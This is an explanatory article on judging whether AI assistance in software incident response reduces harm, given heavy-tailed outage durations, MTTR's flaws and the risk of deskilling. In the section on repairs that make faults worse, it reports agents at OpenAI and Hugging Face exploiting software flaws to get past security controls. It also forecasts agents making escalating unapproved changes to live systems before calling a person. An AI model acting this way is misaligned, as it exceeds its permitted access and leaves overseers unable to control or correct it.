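# Measuring whether AI assistance makes operations safer when failures are heavy-tailed

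## Incidents, averages and heavy tails

An incident is an unplanned disruption or degradation of a software service that people or tools must respond to, such as when a checkout page returns errors, logins become very slow, or a database stops accepting new records. Companies keep engineers on call around the clock for incidents, and many now give part of the work to AI. AI assistance here means any use of AI in operations, from a copilot that advises a human responder to an agent that changes the running system itself.

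Teams and vendors mostly judge AI assistance by the average time to repair a failure. But most incidents are short, a few are very long, and those few do most of the damage. The average therefore swings from one period to the next for reasons unrelated to any tool, and it can improve while rare, severe failures become more likely.

### From alert to review

Site reliability engineers (SREs) keep Google's services running. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) follows one of these engineers through the paging, mitigation, root cause and postmortem stages of a simulated outage. The engineer uses Gemini CLI, a tool that connects Google's language model to the command line.

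Monitoring software pages the engineer, who typically has five minutes to acknowledge. His first job is mitigation, which means stopping the harm to users, often before anyone knows why the service broke. Google keeps a short standard list of ways to do this, such as redirecting traffic, rolling back a release, restarting the service or adding capacity. The AI tool fetches the alert's details, searches the logs, looks for measurements that moved together and proposes a restart. The engineer reads the plan and approves it.

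The restart fails. The tool then finds that this job is the only one failing in its group of machines, which suggests the fault is in the service's own code or configuration rather than the infrastructure. Within two minutes it locates a logic error in a recent configuration change, and it drafts a correction for the engineer to review. The correction rolls out and the service recovers. Finally, the tool assembles a timeline and writes a draft for the postmortem, a written review that identifies causes without assigning blame, and files the follow-up work as bugs.

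An incident's duration depends on how its start and end are defined. The start can be when the fault occurs or when an alarm goes off, and the end can be when users are no longer affected (mitigation) or when engineers have removed the cause (repair). Google's SREs watch the time to mitigation most closely. The choice of end point makes little difference in the simulated outage, because the quick mitigation, a restart, failed and users had to wait for the repair. If the restart had worked, mitigation could have come hours before the repair.

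### Copilots and agents

AI can be involved in this sequence to different degrees, and its most limited role is summarising. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that intercepts an alert before it reaches a person, spends about two minutes querying monitoring data, logs and recent changes, and attaches what it finds, with links to the sources. The system has read-only access.

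Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* is an account of AI-assisted diagnosis from the team that runs Kiro, an AI coding product from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). After an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the team's agent took thirteen and a half minutes to post a diagnosis that narrowed the cause to two candidates, gave the evidence against other explanations and recommended a next action. In a representative month, the agent completed about 250 such investigations unattended, at a median of 13.6 minutes each. Nearly 97% of its calls to other tools only read data, and under the team's rules only humans resolve tickets or change their severity.

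The steps after diagnosis are proposing a fix and carrying it out. AWS also sells customers an operations agent, Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent). AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and nothing runs until a person approves.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues rank these depths from L0 to L4. At L0, people investigate and act. At L1, software investigates and people decide and act; most engineers would call this a copilot. At L2, the software also carries out the change once a human has approved it. At L3, it acts without approval in specific, well-defined situations, and at L4 it manages the whole incident, trying a second remedy if the first one fails. Software at L2 and above counts as an agent here because it changes the running system. A copilot's bad advice wastes time or misleads the person who follows it, but an agent's bad action can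 itself be a failure, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect to spread faster and further than a human's mistake.

*What is AI SRE?*, a guide from Rootly, which sells incident-management software, recommends giving an AI agent authority to act one action at a time rather than authorizing the whole product at once. Querying a log and switching a live database over to its backup carry very different risks, even if the same agent does both.

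### First response in late 2026

AI agents now do much of the first response to incidents. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the on-call version of Devin, Cognition's AI agent, was handling thousands of real production alerts a day. At one customer, Reducto, it responds first to most engineering alerts and often fixes medium-severity problems before paging anyone. At another, AngelList, it handled half of all incidents from start to finish. These are the vendor's own figures, and "handled" is imprecise, but they describe an agent that does much more than assist an engineer.

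In early December 2026 another vendor, the start-up NeuBird, released a product in which an AI agent acts as incident commander and calls in people when it needs their judgment. Stevens (2026) reported the release in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, based on an interview with NeuBird's president. The outlet's video studio was a paid media partner of the conference. The role of incident commander is senior. In Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of guidance for SREs, the incident commander coordinates everyone else and delegates applying the fix to an operations lead.

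AI agents have gained permission to change systems more slowly than permission to inspect them. AWS's agent gained the ability to act on customers' systems in August 2026, according to *What's new*, a dated log of changes to the agent's documentation. Every action that creates or modifies something was switched off by default, and some practitioners would leave those actions off. Beth Adele Long of the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs told Salter (2026), in *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'*, that she favours read-only access during incidents because any write access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, says in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that AI is superhuman at reading logs and traces but still weak at telling a cause from a coincidence.

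Estimates of how many companies use AI in operations depend on who is surveyed. PagerDuty's *Announcing the 2026 State of AI-First Operations Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,000 business leaders, IT leaders and developers, reports that 59% of organisations actively use AI in their operations and 44% require a human when AI repairs a customer-facing system. In a survey covered by Carrier Management (2026), 74% of executives but only 39% of engineers said their organisation was actively using AI on its incident problems. This gap is a reason to be careful with headline adoption rates, since engineers are the people who would be using the tools. The research firm Gartner, which counts a narrower class of dedicated products, forecasts that 85% of enterprises will use them by 2029, up from less than 5% in 2025 (IT Brief New Zealand, *Gartner names Komodor key vendor in AI SRE tooling*,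 2026).

### Mean time to resolve

The figure that most often accompanies these products is MTTR, the mean time to resolve. It is the arithmetic average of incident durations over a period:

MTTR = total duration of all incidents ÷ number of incidents

Atlassian's *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*, a guide from a maker of software for engineering teams, lists four meanings for the R in MTTR: repair, recovery, respond and resolve. They give different numbers for the same event. If a system is down for two hours and the team spends two more making sure the fault cannot return, time to recovery is two hours and time to resolve, in Atlassian's sense, is four. Atlassian adds that many teams count only business hours, so the recorded time for a fault they fix the next morning may leave out the whole night.

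MTTR is still appealing because it is a single number, ticketing systems already hold the data for it, and it tracks how long incidents last, which affects how much they cost. More than two-thirds of the organisations in PagerDuty's survey put their losses in a major incident above $300,000 an hour. Buyers can compare MTTR before and after a purchase, and vendors can present the change as a percentage.

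When AWS put its agent on general sale in March 2026, it cited preview customers who reported up to 75% lower MTTR. Another customer, in an account that AWS published, saw the MTTR of its infrastructure incidents drop from 9.07 hours to 3.25, a cut of 64%. Both are vendor claims. The 75% figure describes the best customer, not the typical one, and the launch announcement doesn't give the number of incidents behind it. The announcement also credits Western Governors University with a "77% improvement in MTTR", but that figure comes from a single investigation, which took 28 minutes against an estimated two hours without the tool. It therefore compares one incident with an estimate, not one measured average with another.

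The drop from 9.07 to 3.25 hours is more serious evidence because it compares averages that the customer recorded. How much it means depends on how many incidents fell into each period and how long the longest ones lasted. Unlike some vendors, Rootly declines to justify a trial of its tool by a percentage cut in MTTR. It argues that averages hide differences in severity and the spread of results, and can reward quick but risky action.

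### Ten incidents

A single long incident can dominate the mean. Suppose ten incidents last 8, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50, 70 and 730 minutes. They total 1,000 minutes, so the mean, or MTTR, is 100 minutes, even though nine of the incidents last 70 minutes or less and the other lasts more than seven times the mean.

The median is the middle of the sorted list, here halfway between the fifth and sixth values, or 27.5 minutes. It describes the ordinary incident much better than the mean does. The 90th percentile is the duration that 90% of incidents do not exceed, which in this list is 70 minutes. Neither figure shows how bad the worst incident was, since both would be the same if it had lasted 73 minutes or a month.

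The mean does reflect the long incident, but this causes a different problem. The 730-minute incident accounts for 73% of all downtime. If the next period has the same nine ordinary incidents and, by chance, no long one, MTTR falls to 30 minutes. That is a 70% reduction, about as much as the vendors advertise, even though nobody has changed anything.

### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential, so a few cases can make up much of the total. If incident durations followed an exponential distribution, an incident that had lasted five hours would be exactly as likely to end in the next minute as one that had just begun. With heavy-tailed durations, the longer an incident has lasted, the longer it tends to continue. This is plausible for hard outages, because after five hours the team has already tried the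 easy explanations.

Two heavy-tailed distributions come up again and again. The first is the lognormal, a skewed distribution whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply together, as they might when an obscure fault meets a missing log and an engineer who is new to the service. In a formula, a lognormal duration X is

X = e^(μ + σZ)

where Z is a random number from the standard bell curve, μ sets the typical duration and σ sets how widely durations spread. A lognormal can produce huge values, but its mean and variance (the usual measure of spread) are always finite.

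The other is the power law, or Pareto distribution. Here the chance that a duration exceeds x falls as x to the power of minus alpha:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α, for x above a minimum m

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower value means a heavier tail. When α is 1, doubling a duration halves the chance that an outage exceeds it, however long the duration is. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, which makes the usual margins of error around an average unreliable. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. Real outages always end, so in practice the recorded average is finite but keeps climbing as records accumulate, because eventually an incident outweighs most of what came before.

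The table sets the two beside an exponential. All three have a median of 30 minutes, and the other settings are illustrative.

| Distribution of durations | Mean | 1 incident in 100 exceeds | 1 in 1,000 exceeds | 1 in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 43 minutes | 3.3 hours | 5 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 92 minutes | 16 hours | 2.1 days | 5.5 days |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 101 minutes | 13 hours | 3.7 days | 25 days |

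If a service has 100 incidents a year, its one-in-a-hundred incident happens about once a year. The lognormal and the power law give similar sizes for that incident, with the power law's slightly smaller. The two diverge at the once-a-decade incident, and at the once-a-century incident they differ more than fourfold. Very few teams have records that long.

An AI tool could halve the length of the nine ordinary incidents in the team's set of ten but stretch the long one from 730 minutes to 1,000, perhaps because the agent's first repair made the fault harder to find. Total downtime would rise from 1,000 minutes to 1,135. But if the team measured over a period with no long incident, it would report that MTTR had fallen 85%, from 100 minutes to 15. A better tool that halved the length of every incident, including the long ones, would produce the same 15 minutes over that period, so the team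 would need other evidence to distinguish the two.

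## Deciding what counts as harm

To measure whether AI assistance made operations safer, a team first has to define "safer" as a quantity. It could mean that engineers get fewer pages, that faults end sooner, that users lose less time, or that the whole service is less likely to go down for half a day. AI assistance can improve one of these and worsen another. A team that picks its measure after seeing the results will usually find one that improved, so it should choose the measure and write it down before the tool goes live.

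In the blog post *MTTR* (Surfing Complexity, 2024), Lorin Hochstein suggests starting by asking whether most of an organisation's lost availability comes from many short incidents or a few long ones. If it comes from a few long ones, a measure that mostly reflects the short incidents will miss most of the harm.

### Five measures

Five measures are in common use or easy to compute, and different people bear what each one counts.

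| Measure | What it counts | Who bears it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident count | Incidents that the team declares | Engineers on call, who answer the pages | How long incidents last and how many users they reach |
| Mean duration (MTTR) | Total duration divided by incident count | Nobody directly; it describes the responders' average job | How many incidents there are and how many users they reach |
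| Total downtime | Minutes of incident, added up | Users as a group, and the engineers working on the fault | How many users each incident reaches |
| Full-outage minutes | Duration multiplied by the share of users affected, added up | The average user | Whether the harm comes in small pieces or all at once |
| Severe failures | Incidents beyond a size fixed in advance | The users caught in them, and the company | Everything below the line |

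Full-outage minutes need some explanation. If an incident lasts 100 minutes and reaches 1% of users, it costs one full-outage minute, the same as a one-minute failure for everybody. The sum over a year is the time for which the average user had no working service:

harm = d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ

where d is an incident's duration in minutes and s is the share of users it affects.

Other industries have counted this way for decades. Electricity regulators use SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index. The State of Michigan calculates it by adding up every customer's minutes of interruption in a year and dividing by the number of customers. American telecoms rules, set out in the Federal Communications Commission's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), use "user minutes", the duration of an outage multiplied by the number of users it potentially affects. A cable company must report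 a telephone outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches 900,000 user minutes, which is half an hour for 30,000 people. Dividing user minutes by the total number of users gives full-outage minutes.

The share of users affected is harder to establish than the duration. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google measured it for Gmail and its other office applications. Google's team used each user's own requests to track whether the service was up for that user. After a successful request, the service counts as up until a request fails, and after a failure it counts as down until one succeeds. Gaps longer than a cutoff, 30 minutes for Gmail, count as neither. Adding up the minutes across users gives everyone's time equal weight. The share of requests that fail is simpler to calculate, but it gives more weight to the most active users, who send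 a thousand times as many requests as the least active. It also makes outages look smaller than they were, because many people stop trying during one.

The same paper criticizes yes-or-no definitions of downtime. Google's contracts with these customers defined downtime as a user error rate above 5%, so a 5.1% error rate counted the same as 99%, and a 5% rate didn't count.

### When the mix of incidents changes

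MTTR has a fault unrelated to heavy tails. Suppose a service has 100 incidents in a year, 80 lasting 20 minutes each and 20 lasting 400 minutes each. AI assistance could change this mix in two ways.

| | Incidents | Total downtime | MTTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 9,600 minutes | 96 minutes |
| AI clears 60 of the short incidents before anyone declares them | 40 | 8,400 minutes | 210 minutes |
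| AI-written changes add 100 incidents of 10 minutes | 200 | 10,600 minutes | 53 minutes |

When AI clears the short incidents, users lose less time and engineers get fewer pages, but MTTR more than doubles. When AI-written changes add a hundred small failures, users lose more time, but MTTR falls by 45%. In both cases, the remaining original incidents last as long as before, and the average changes only because the mix of incidents has changed. This is called a composition effect.

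*AI SRE Tools and the MTTR Problem*, by the vendor OpsPilot, points out that MTTR doesn't capture the gain when a team goes from 12 significant incidents a month to 4 because OpsPilot's tool catches the other 8 early. The numbers are a sales illustration, but the arithmetic is sound. The same arithmetic makes a tool look better when it causes extra small failures, which vendors have less reason to mention.

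Electric utilities ran into the same problem. Their counterpart of MTTR is CAIDI, the average length of an interruption, which is SAIDI divided by the average number of interruptions per customer. *Reevaluating CAIDI's Relevance*, from the equipment maker S&C Electric, compares a utility whose customers lose three hours a year in one outage with one whose customers lose twelve hours in four outages. Both have a CAIDI of three hours. T&D World's *The Reliability Triangle* notes that CAIDI can get worse even when the number of interruptions and the total minutes lost both fall.

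Incident count moves in the right direction in both of the AI cases, but it greatly exaggerates the change. Clearing the short incidents cuts the count by 60% but downtime by only 12.5%, and the extra small failures double the count while adding about 10% to downtime. Total downtime is the better guide here, but it depends on what the team declares as an incident. If each of the 60 cleared faults still caused users five minutes of downtime before the AI tool caught it, the true total is 8,700 minutes, 300 of which appear in no incident record.

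### The outage a user lands in

Users often think outages are much longer than the operator's average suggests, and they may be right. In *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (June 2026), AWS engineer Marc Brooker gives the example of a customer who hears that a service's MTTR is under a minute but finds that the average outage lasts an hour. He attributes this to the inspection paradox. Someone who arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long interval than a short one, because long intervals take up more of the time.

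The same effect occurs with class sizes, which don't involve time. Huang (2019), in *STAT253/317 Winter 2019 Lecture 18*, imagines a university with four classes of 10 students and one of 100. The average class has 28 students. But 100 of the 140 students are in the large class, so the average student is in a class of about 74.

For outages the formula takes three steps. Let the durations be X₁ to Xₙ, and let users arrive at a steady rate. Of the users who arrive during an outage, the share who land in any particular one equals its share of the total downtime. The average length of the outage they land in is therefore each duration multiplied by that share, and added up:

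(X₁² + X₂² + … + Xₙ²) ÷ (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)

Over many outages this approaches E[X²]/E[X], where E means the long-run average. Finally, a user is equally likely to arrive at any point in the outage, so on average half of it is still to come:

expected remaining wait = E[X²] / (2E[X])

Brooker also writes this as half the sum of the mean duration and the variance divided by the mean, so for a given mean, the expected remaining wait grows with the spread of durations. If every outage had the same length, the expected remaining wait would be half the mean. With a heavy tail it can be several times the mean, and under a power law with a tail index of 2 or less it is infinite.

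Brooker's worked example has a median recovery time of 30 minutes and a 99th percentile of 600. He fits a lognormal to those two numbers and reports an MTTR of just over an hour and a customer experience of "around 6 hours". The calculation is short enough to repeat. In a lognormal the 99th percentile lies 2.326 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, so

σ = ln(600/30) / 2.326 = 1.29

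mean duration = 30 × e^(σ²/2) = 69 minutes

average length of the outage a user lands in = 30 × e^(3σ²/2) = 361 minutes, or 6 hours

average remaining wait = half of that, or 3 hours

The "around 6 hours" is therefore the full length of the outage, including the part before the user arrived, while the formula now in the post gives the remaining wait, 3 hours. The figures differ because Brooker's first version gave the formula without the 2, for which 6 hours was correct, and he later added the 2 without updating the example. A user who opens the application partway through the outage waits 3 hours on average, while one who was already working when it began loses the full length. Brooker adds that he chose the lognormal for convenience and doubts that it fits recovery times particularly well, so the exact hours matter less than the gap between them and the MTTR.

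Reporting the user's average in place of MTTR would not fix the composition problem. In the service with 80 short and 20 long incidents, the outage a user encounters lasts 337 minutes on average. If AI clears 60 of the short incidents, that average rises to 382 minutes, and if AI-written changes add 100 small failures, it falls to 306. It moves in the wrong direction both times because it covers only people who have already hit an outage and doesn't measure how many do.

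Adding up all the users' waiting time, rather than averaging it, solves this. If users arrive steadily and everyone waits until service returns, the total is proportional to the sum of the squared durations, and the 20 long incidents in this service account for 99% of it. Clearing 60 short incidents reduces users' waiting by less than 1%, although it reduces downtime by 12.5% and pages by 60%. Real users give up and come back later, so squaring the durations overstates the waiting caused by long incidents, but a tool that helps only with short incidents may still help engineers a lot while barely helping users.

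### Where to draw the line for severe failures

Full-outage minutes count every minute equally, whether it is isolated or part of a major outage. Hauer and colleagues compare ten seconds of trouble at the top of every hour with six hours of trouble once a quarter, during peak use. The ten-second failures add up to about 6.1 hours a quarter, so the totals are almost equal. But users can retry after a ten-second failure, whereas they lose most of a working day in the six-hour one. A team therefore needs to count severe failures as well as total minutes, and to set the threshold for "severe" before anyone sees the data.

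The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) already sets thresholds of this kind. A cloud provider has a significant incident if a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's users in the EU or over 1 million of them, whichever number is smaller. Other criteria apply regardless of duration, including a death or a direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Incidents too small to qualify individually count together as one significant incident if they have the same apparent cause, occur at least twice in six months and together exceed the limit for financial loss.

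A thirty-minute threshold is probably too low for studying the tail, because a service could exceed it fairly often without causing anything its users would remember. The form of the rule is still worth copying, because it combines duration with reach and leaves little to argue about afterward.

Some harm doesn't show up in user minutes. In September 2025 a botched network upgrade at the Australian telecoms company Optus stopped emergency calls for almost 14 hours, while ordinary voice calls were rerouted and still worked, as RNZ (2025) reported. Of 605 emergency calls, 455 failed to connect, according to AAP. A count of only the users whose calls failed would have made the outage look negligible on a national network. American rules set separate tests for emergency lines. A failure of 911 call processing at certain switches is reportable after 30 minutes, however few users it affects. A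 software team can also set separate tests for the few functions where any failure is serious, and for losses such as deleted data, which last long after the service is back.

Money can serve as a common unit for all of these, and outage costs vary widely enough to matter. In a survey of data-centre operators by the Uptime Institute (2026), 57% put the cost of their most recent major outage above $100,000, and one in five put their most recent impactful outage above $1 million. But companies often have to estimate their losses, including lost sales, refunds and damaged reputation, and two careful people can reach estimates that differ several-fold. Full-outage minutes are a cruder measure but much harder to dispute, so they suit a comparison in which somebody wants a particular answer.

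### A service with 100 incidents a year

The running example is an invented service with realistic durations. They come from Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, who based them on a company that appears as "Company B" in a Google study of incident metrics. The service has 100 incidents a year. Durations follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 70 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.25 on the log scale, so about 5% of incidents end within 9 minutes and another 5% last more than 9 hours. The mean is

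70 × e^(1.25²/2) = 153 minutes

and the longest tenth of incidents account for about half of the downtime. (Hochstein reads that kind of concentration as a sign of a power law, but a lognormal produces it too.)

Each of these ordinary incidents reaches 1% of users, so a year's harm is 100 × 153 × 0.01, or 153 full-outage minutes. If AI assistance halved the duration of every ordinary incident, which would be an excellent result, it would prevent 76.5 full-outage minutes of harm a year.

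A severe failure, in this example, is an outage that costs at least 720 full-outage minutes, such as 12 hours for every user. An ordinary incident at 1% of users would have to last 50 days to do as much damage. The break-even rate is the number of extra severe failures a year that would cancel the saving:

76.5 ÷ 720 = 0.106 a year, or one every 9.4 years

"Extra" outages are those beyond the number the service would have had without AI. If AI assistance causes one extra 12-hour outage for everyone more often than once every 9.4 years, users are worse off than before, even though every ordinary incident is half as long.

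The extra outage would barely change MTTR. In the year it happens, the service has 100 incidents averaging 76.5 minutes and one of 720, for an MTTR of 83 minutes. The team could truthfully report a 46% improvement on the old MTTR of 153 minutes, even though harm to users rose from 153 full-outage minutes to nearly 800. A 12-hour incident is not very unusual in duration. This one did so much damage because it reached every user, and MTTR does not account for how many users an incident reaches.

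The 9.4 years depends on the assumptions, and a team should put in its own.

| Assumption changed | Saved per year, in full-outage minutes | One extra severe failure cancels the saving if it comes every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 9.4 years |
| AI shortens ordinary incidents by 10%, not 50% | 15.3 | 47 years |
| Ordinary incidents reach 5% of users | 382.5 | 1.9 years |
| The severe failure lasts 4 hours | 76.5 | 3.1 years |
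| Each minute of a severe failure counts double | 76.5 | 18.8 years |

The 10% row may be the most worrying, because a modest tool saves so little that one additional disaster in 47 years would cancel the benefit. The last row is for teams that think a long total outage does more harm per minute than scattered small ones, as Hauer and colleagues' comparison suggests. There is no correct weight, but a team that writes one down can at least see how much its conclusion depends on it.

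### Three hypotheses

With harm defined, "AI assistance makes operations safer" becomes a claim about how many incidents of each size a service has in a year. An exceedance curve shows this in one line. The horizontal axis gives the size of an incident in full-outage minutes, and the height of the curve is the number of incidents a year that exceed that size. The curve starts at the total number of incidents on the left and falls towards zero on the right. Each incident raises the curve by one at every size up to its own, so the area underneath, on ordinary axes, is the total harm in a year. (People usually draw these curves on logarithmic axes, because otherwise the right-hand end is too low to see.)

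In the running example without AI, 50 incidents a year exceed the median of 0.7 full-outage minutes, and 5 exceed about 5.5. When AI halves the durations, those counts fall to 29 and 1.4. The curve for operations with AI is therefore well below the curve without AI across the ordinary sizes. Three hypotheses differ on where the curve with AI lies for larger incidents.

**Improvement throughout.** The curve with AI stays below the curve without AI at every failure size, so severe failures become rarer or smaller along with the rest. If AI also halved the length of the 12-hour outages, each would count as 360 full-outage minutes instead of 720.

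If AI speeds up the handling of ordinary incidents but makes no difference to disasters, the curve with AI starts below the curve without it, then rises to meet it, and the two coincide from there. The service still avoids 76.5 full-outage minutes a year.

In a **tail shift**, the curve with AI starts below the curve without AI, crosses it and stays above it on the right. Ordinary incidents are shorter or fewer, but severe failures are more frequent or larger, perhaps because an agent with permission to change the system can cause a large failure itself.

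AI assistance that causes a tail shift still does more good than harm if the area gained on the left is larger than the area lost on the right. One extra 12-hour outage every 20 years adds an average of 36 full-outage minutes a year, while faster repairs save 76.5, so users lose less service in total. The company may still decide against the assistance if one such outage could put it out of business, or if the users who suffer the outage are not the ones who benefit from faster repairs.

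As with the earlier set of ten incidents, a team can't use MTTR to tell the three hypotheses apart, because under all of them it falls from 153 minutes to about 77 in almost every year. The curves differ only at the far right, where one service might produce a single data point in a decade, so a team would need many more service-years of data than it has to rule out a tail shift.

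## How AI assistance could make rare failures worse or better

When a team has too few severe failures to count, it has to judge safety partly by how AI assistance changes the work. If it knows what could plausibly change the frequency or severity of these failures, it can look for early signs of those causes in its records and avoid the riskiest ways of using AI.

Researchers and practitioners have proposed several ways AI assistance could make rare failures worse. Engineers who no longer handle routine faults may lose the skill to handle hard ones. An agent that fails to repair a fault may make it worse. Services that rely on the same AI tool may fail together. Clearing away small failures may let large ones build up. There is also a good case that AI will make severe failures rarer, mainly by catching faults early and speeding up diagnosis. Most of the evidence on either side comes from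 other industries, from older kinds of automation or from people with products to sell.

### Lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to human operators, who have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more knowledge of the plant than running it normally does, but operators used to gain that knowledge by running the plant themselves, which the automation now does. Bainbridge concluded that operators of an automated plant need more skill and training than before.

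Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies this to engineers on call. He predicts that MTTR will fall for most incidents, but that complex incidents will take much longer because responders will no longer know their systems. Kalache works at Rootly, which has helped build an incident simulator of the kind he recommends, so he has a commercial interest. But his prediction is specific enough to test.

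The running example shows how easily a team could miss this. Suppose AI halves the length of 90 of the team's 100 incidents, but engineers take 30% longer to resolve the longest ten, which cause about half of the downtime. The median duration halves, and MTTR falls from 153 minutes to 136. MTTR would rise only if the longest ten incidents took over 50% longer.

Palcuie has the same worry at Anthropic and says he has not resolved it. He thinks senior responders are good because they have suffered through past outages and watched other people debug. Junior engineers learn on the easier incidents, which are the ones AI takes over first.

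The best measurements of skill loss come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), studied experienced Polish doctors before and after their clinics introduced such software, counting only the examinations done without it. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats this as a signal for further research, because the study made a single before-and-after comparison and something else may have changed between the two periods.

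A later trial did not find the loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
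|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

Pedersen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people work unaided again. On-call engineers are more like the Polish doctors, because they use AI for most incidents and occasionally meet one it can't handle, so they may not work unaided for long enough to recover. Doctors using AI also still steer the instrument and watch the screen, while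 an engineer whose agent fixes a fault overnight gets no practice from it. However, spotting polyps is a visual skill and may fade differently from the ability to reason about a broken database.

Engineers may also never learn a system if AI writes it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI assistance on a coding task with 26 who did not. The AI group scored 89% and the other group 69%. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the other group. Recalling a line is a crude test of understanding, but someone who can't remember any of the code is poorly placed to debug it during an outage.

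Some evidence suggests that AI doesn't reduce how much troubleshooting people do. *Evolving with AI* (2026), an analysis of two years of developers' activity logs, found no trend in debugging among developers who used AI, while debugging fell among those who did not. Debugging at a desk is much calmer than handling an outage, but it is still practice. Teams can also practice through drills.

If engineers lost practice, the time they need once an incident reaches them would increase gradually, over months or years. The average for those incidents will rise anyway because AI removes the easy ones, so the team has to compare faults of similar difficulty. Incidents that happen while the AI tool is unavailable are especially useful because they show how engineers who normally rely on the tool manage without it.

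### Repairs that make the fault worse

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, describes a failure that could happen even if engineers stayed skilled and alert. He regards operations as a control problem, in which someone keeps acting to hold a system in a healthy state. An agent that does this work is a very complicated control system. It needs that complexity to handle many kinds of fault, but the complexity also makes its behaviour hard for people to predict.

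His scenario starts with a team that lets agents change the live system without approval. The agents fix most incidents, but then they encounter one they can't fix. Instead of calling a person, they attempt a repair that makes things worse, and then attempt another. When people finally get involved, they have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

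This is a forecast, and Hochstein doesn't report an outage that unfolded this way. His evidence that agents do unexpected things comes from security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to get past security controls and finish their tasks. He also expects better models to be harder to predict, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human.

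A wrong diagnosis is a likely way for this to start. Palcuie describes one that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, kept repeating. Anthropic's servers cache intermediate results for each conversation so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. When the cache breaks, the servers must redo a lot of work, and a graph shows requests roughly doubling when errors appear, then both falling together. Each time Palcuie showed Claude this pattern, it concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He could write the answer into its instructions, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake in other situations.

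Adding servers doesn't repair a broken cache, so a team that takes this advice loses time during an outage. An agent with permission to add the servers itself would also be changing a system it had misunderstood. Newer models may handle this graph better. People also find it hard to tell a cause from a coincidence.

Requiring a person to approve each repair is a weak safeguard when that person knows less about the fault than the agent appears to. Palcuie says that a new member of the team would immediately believe the capacity explanation. Sánchez's review found that doctors behaved similarly. Their accuracy in reading images dropped sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and even doctors with training in AI followed its mistaken advice. The studies were small or had design limits.

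### What older automation did

Software teams used automation long before language models, and their incident reports record how it behaved. In 2024, researchers at the VOID, a public database of such reports, searched more than 10,000 of them for terms such as "automated", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm". They found 459 reports, then coded them and narrowed the set to 189 (Nash, 2024, *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*).

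The researchers read these and labelled automation's role with six codes: it detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair, was involved in the solution, required manual intervention, or was the subject of follow-up work. Automation often had several roles in the same incident. In 75% of the incidents, people had to step in to resolve the problem.

Some of the automation made matters worse. The VOID (2024) lists retry storms, in which programs keep repeating failed requests until the extra traffic overwhelms a recovering service. In other cases, automation interfered with access to the logs or interacted unexpectedly with other components. These failures resemble the ones Hochstein fears, and they happened with automation much simpler than an AI agent.

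Companies rarely write a public report about a fault that software fixed by itself in seconds, so the study misses most of automation's successes, and its 75% figure is not the rate at which automation fails. The search terms also favoured failures, since phrases like "retry storm" describe automation going wrong. The study is good evidence that automation can make an incident worse in recognisable ways, but it can't show how often this happens, or whether the same services would have had more severe failures without automation.

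If an AI agent is making incidents worse, their timelines may show several automated repairs, a late call to a person, and then a long recovery. Durations may also split into two groups, with many very short incidents that the agent fixed and a few very long ones that it didn't. However, agents make more attempts on harder faults, so long incidents will contain more attempts even if every attempt was harmless. Stronger evidence of harm is that errors rise, or reach new services, straight after an automated action.

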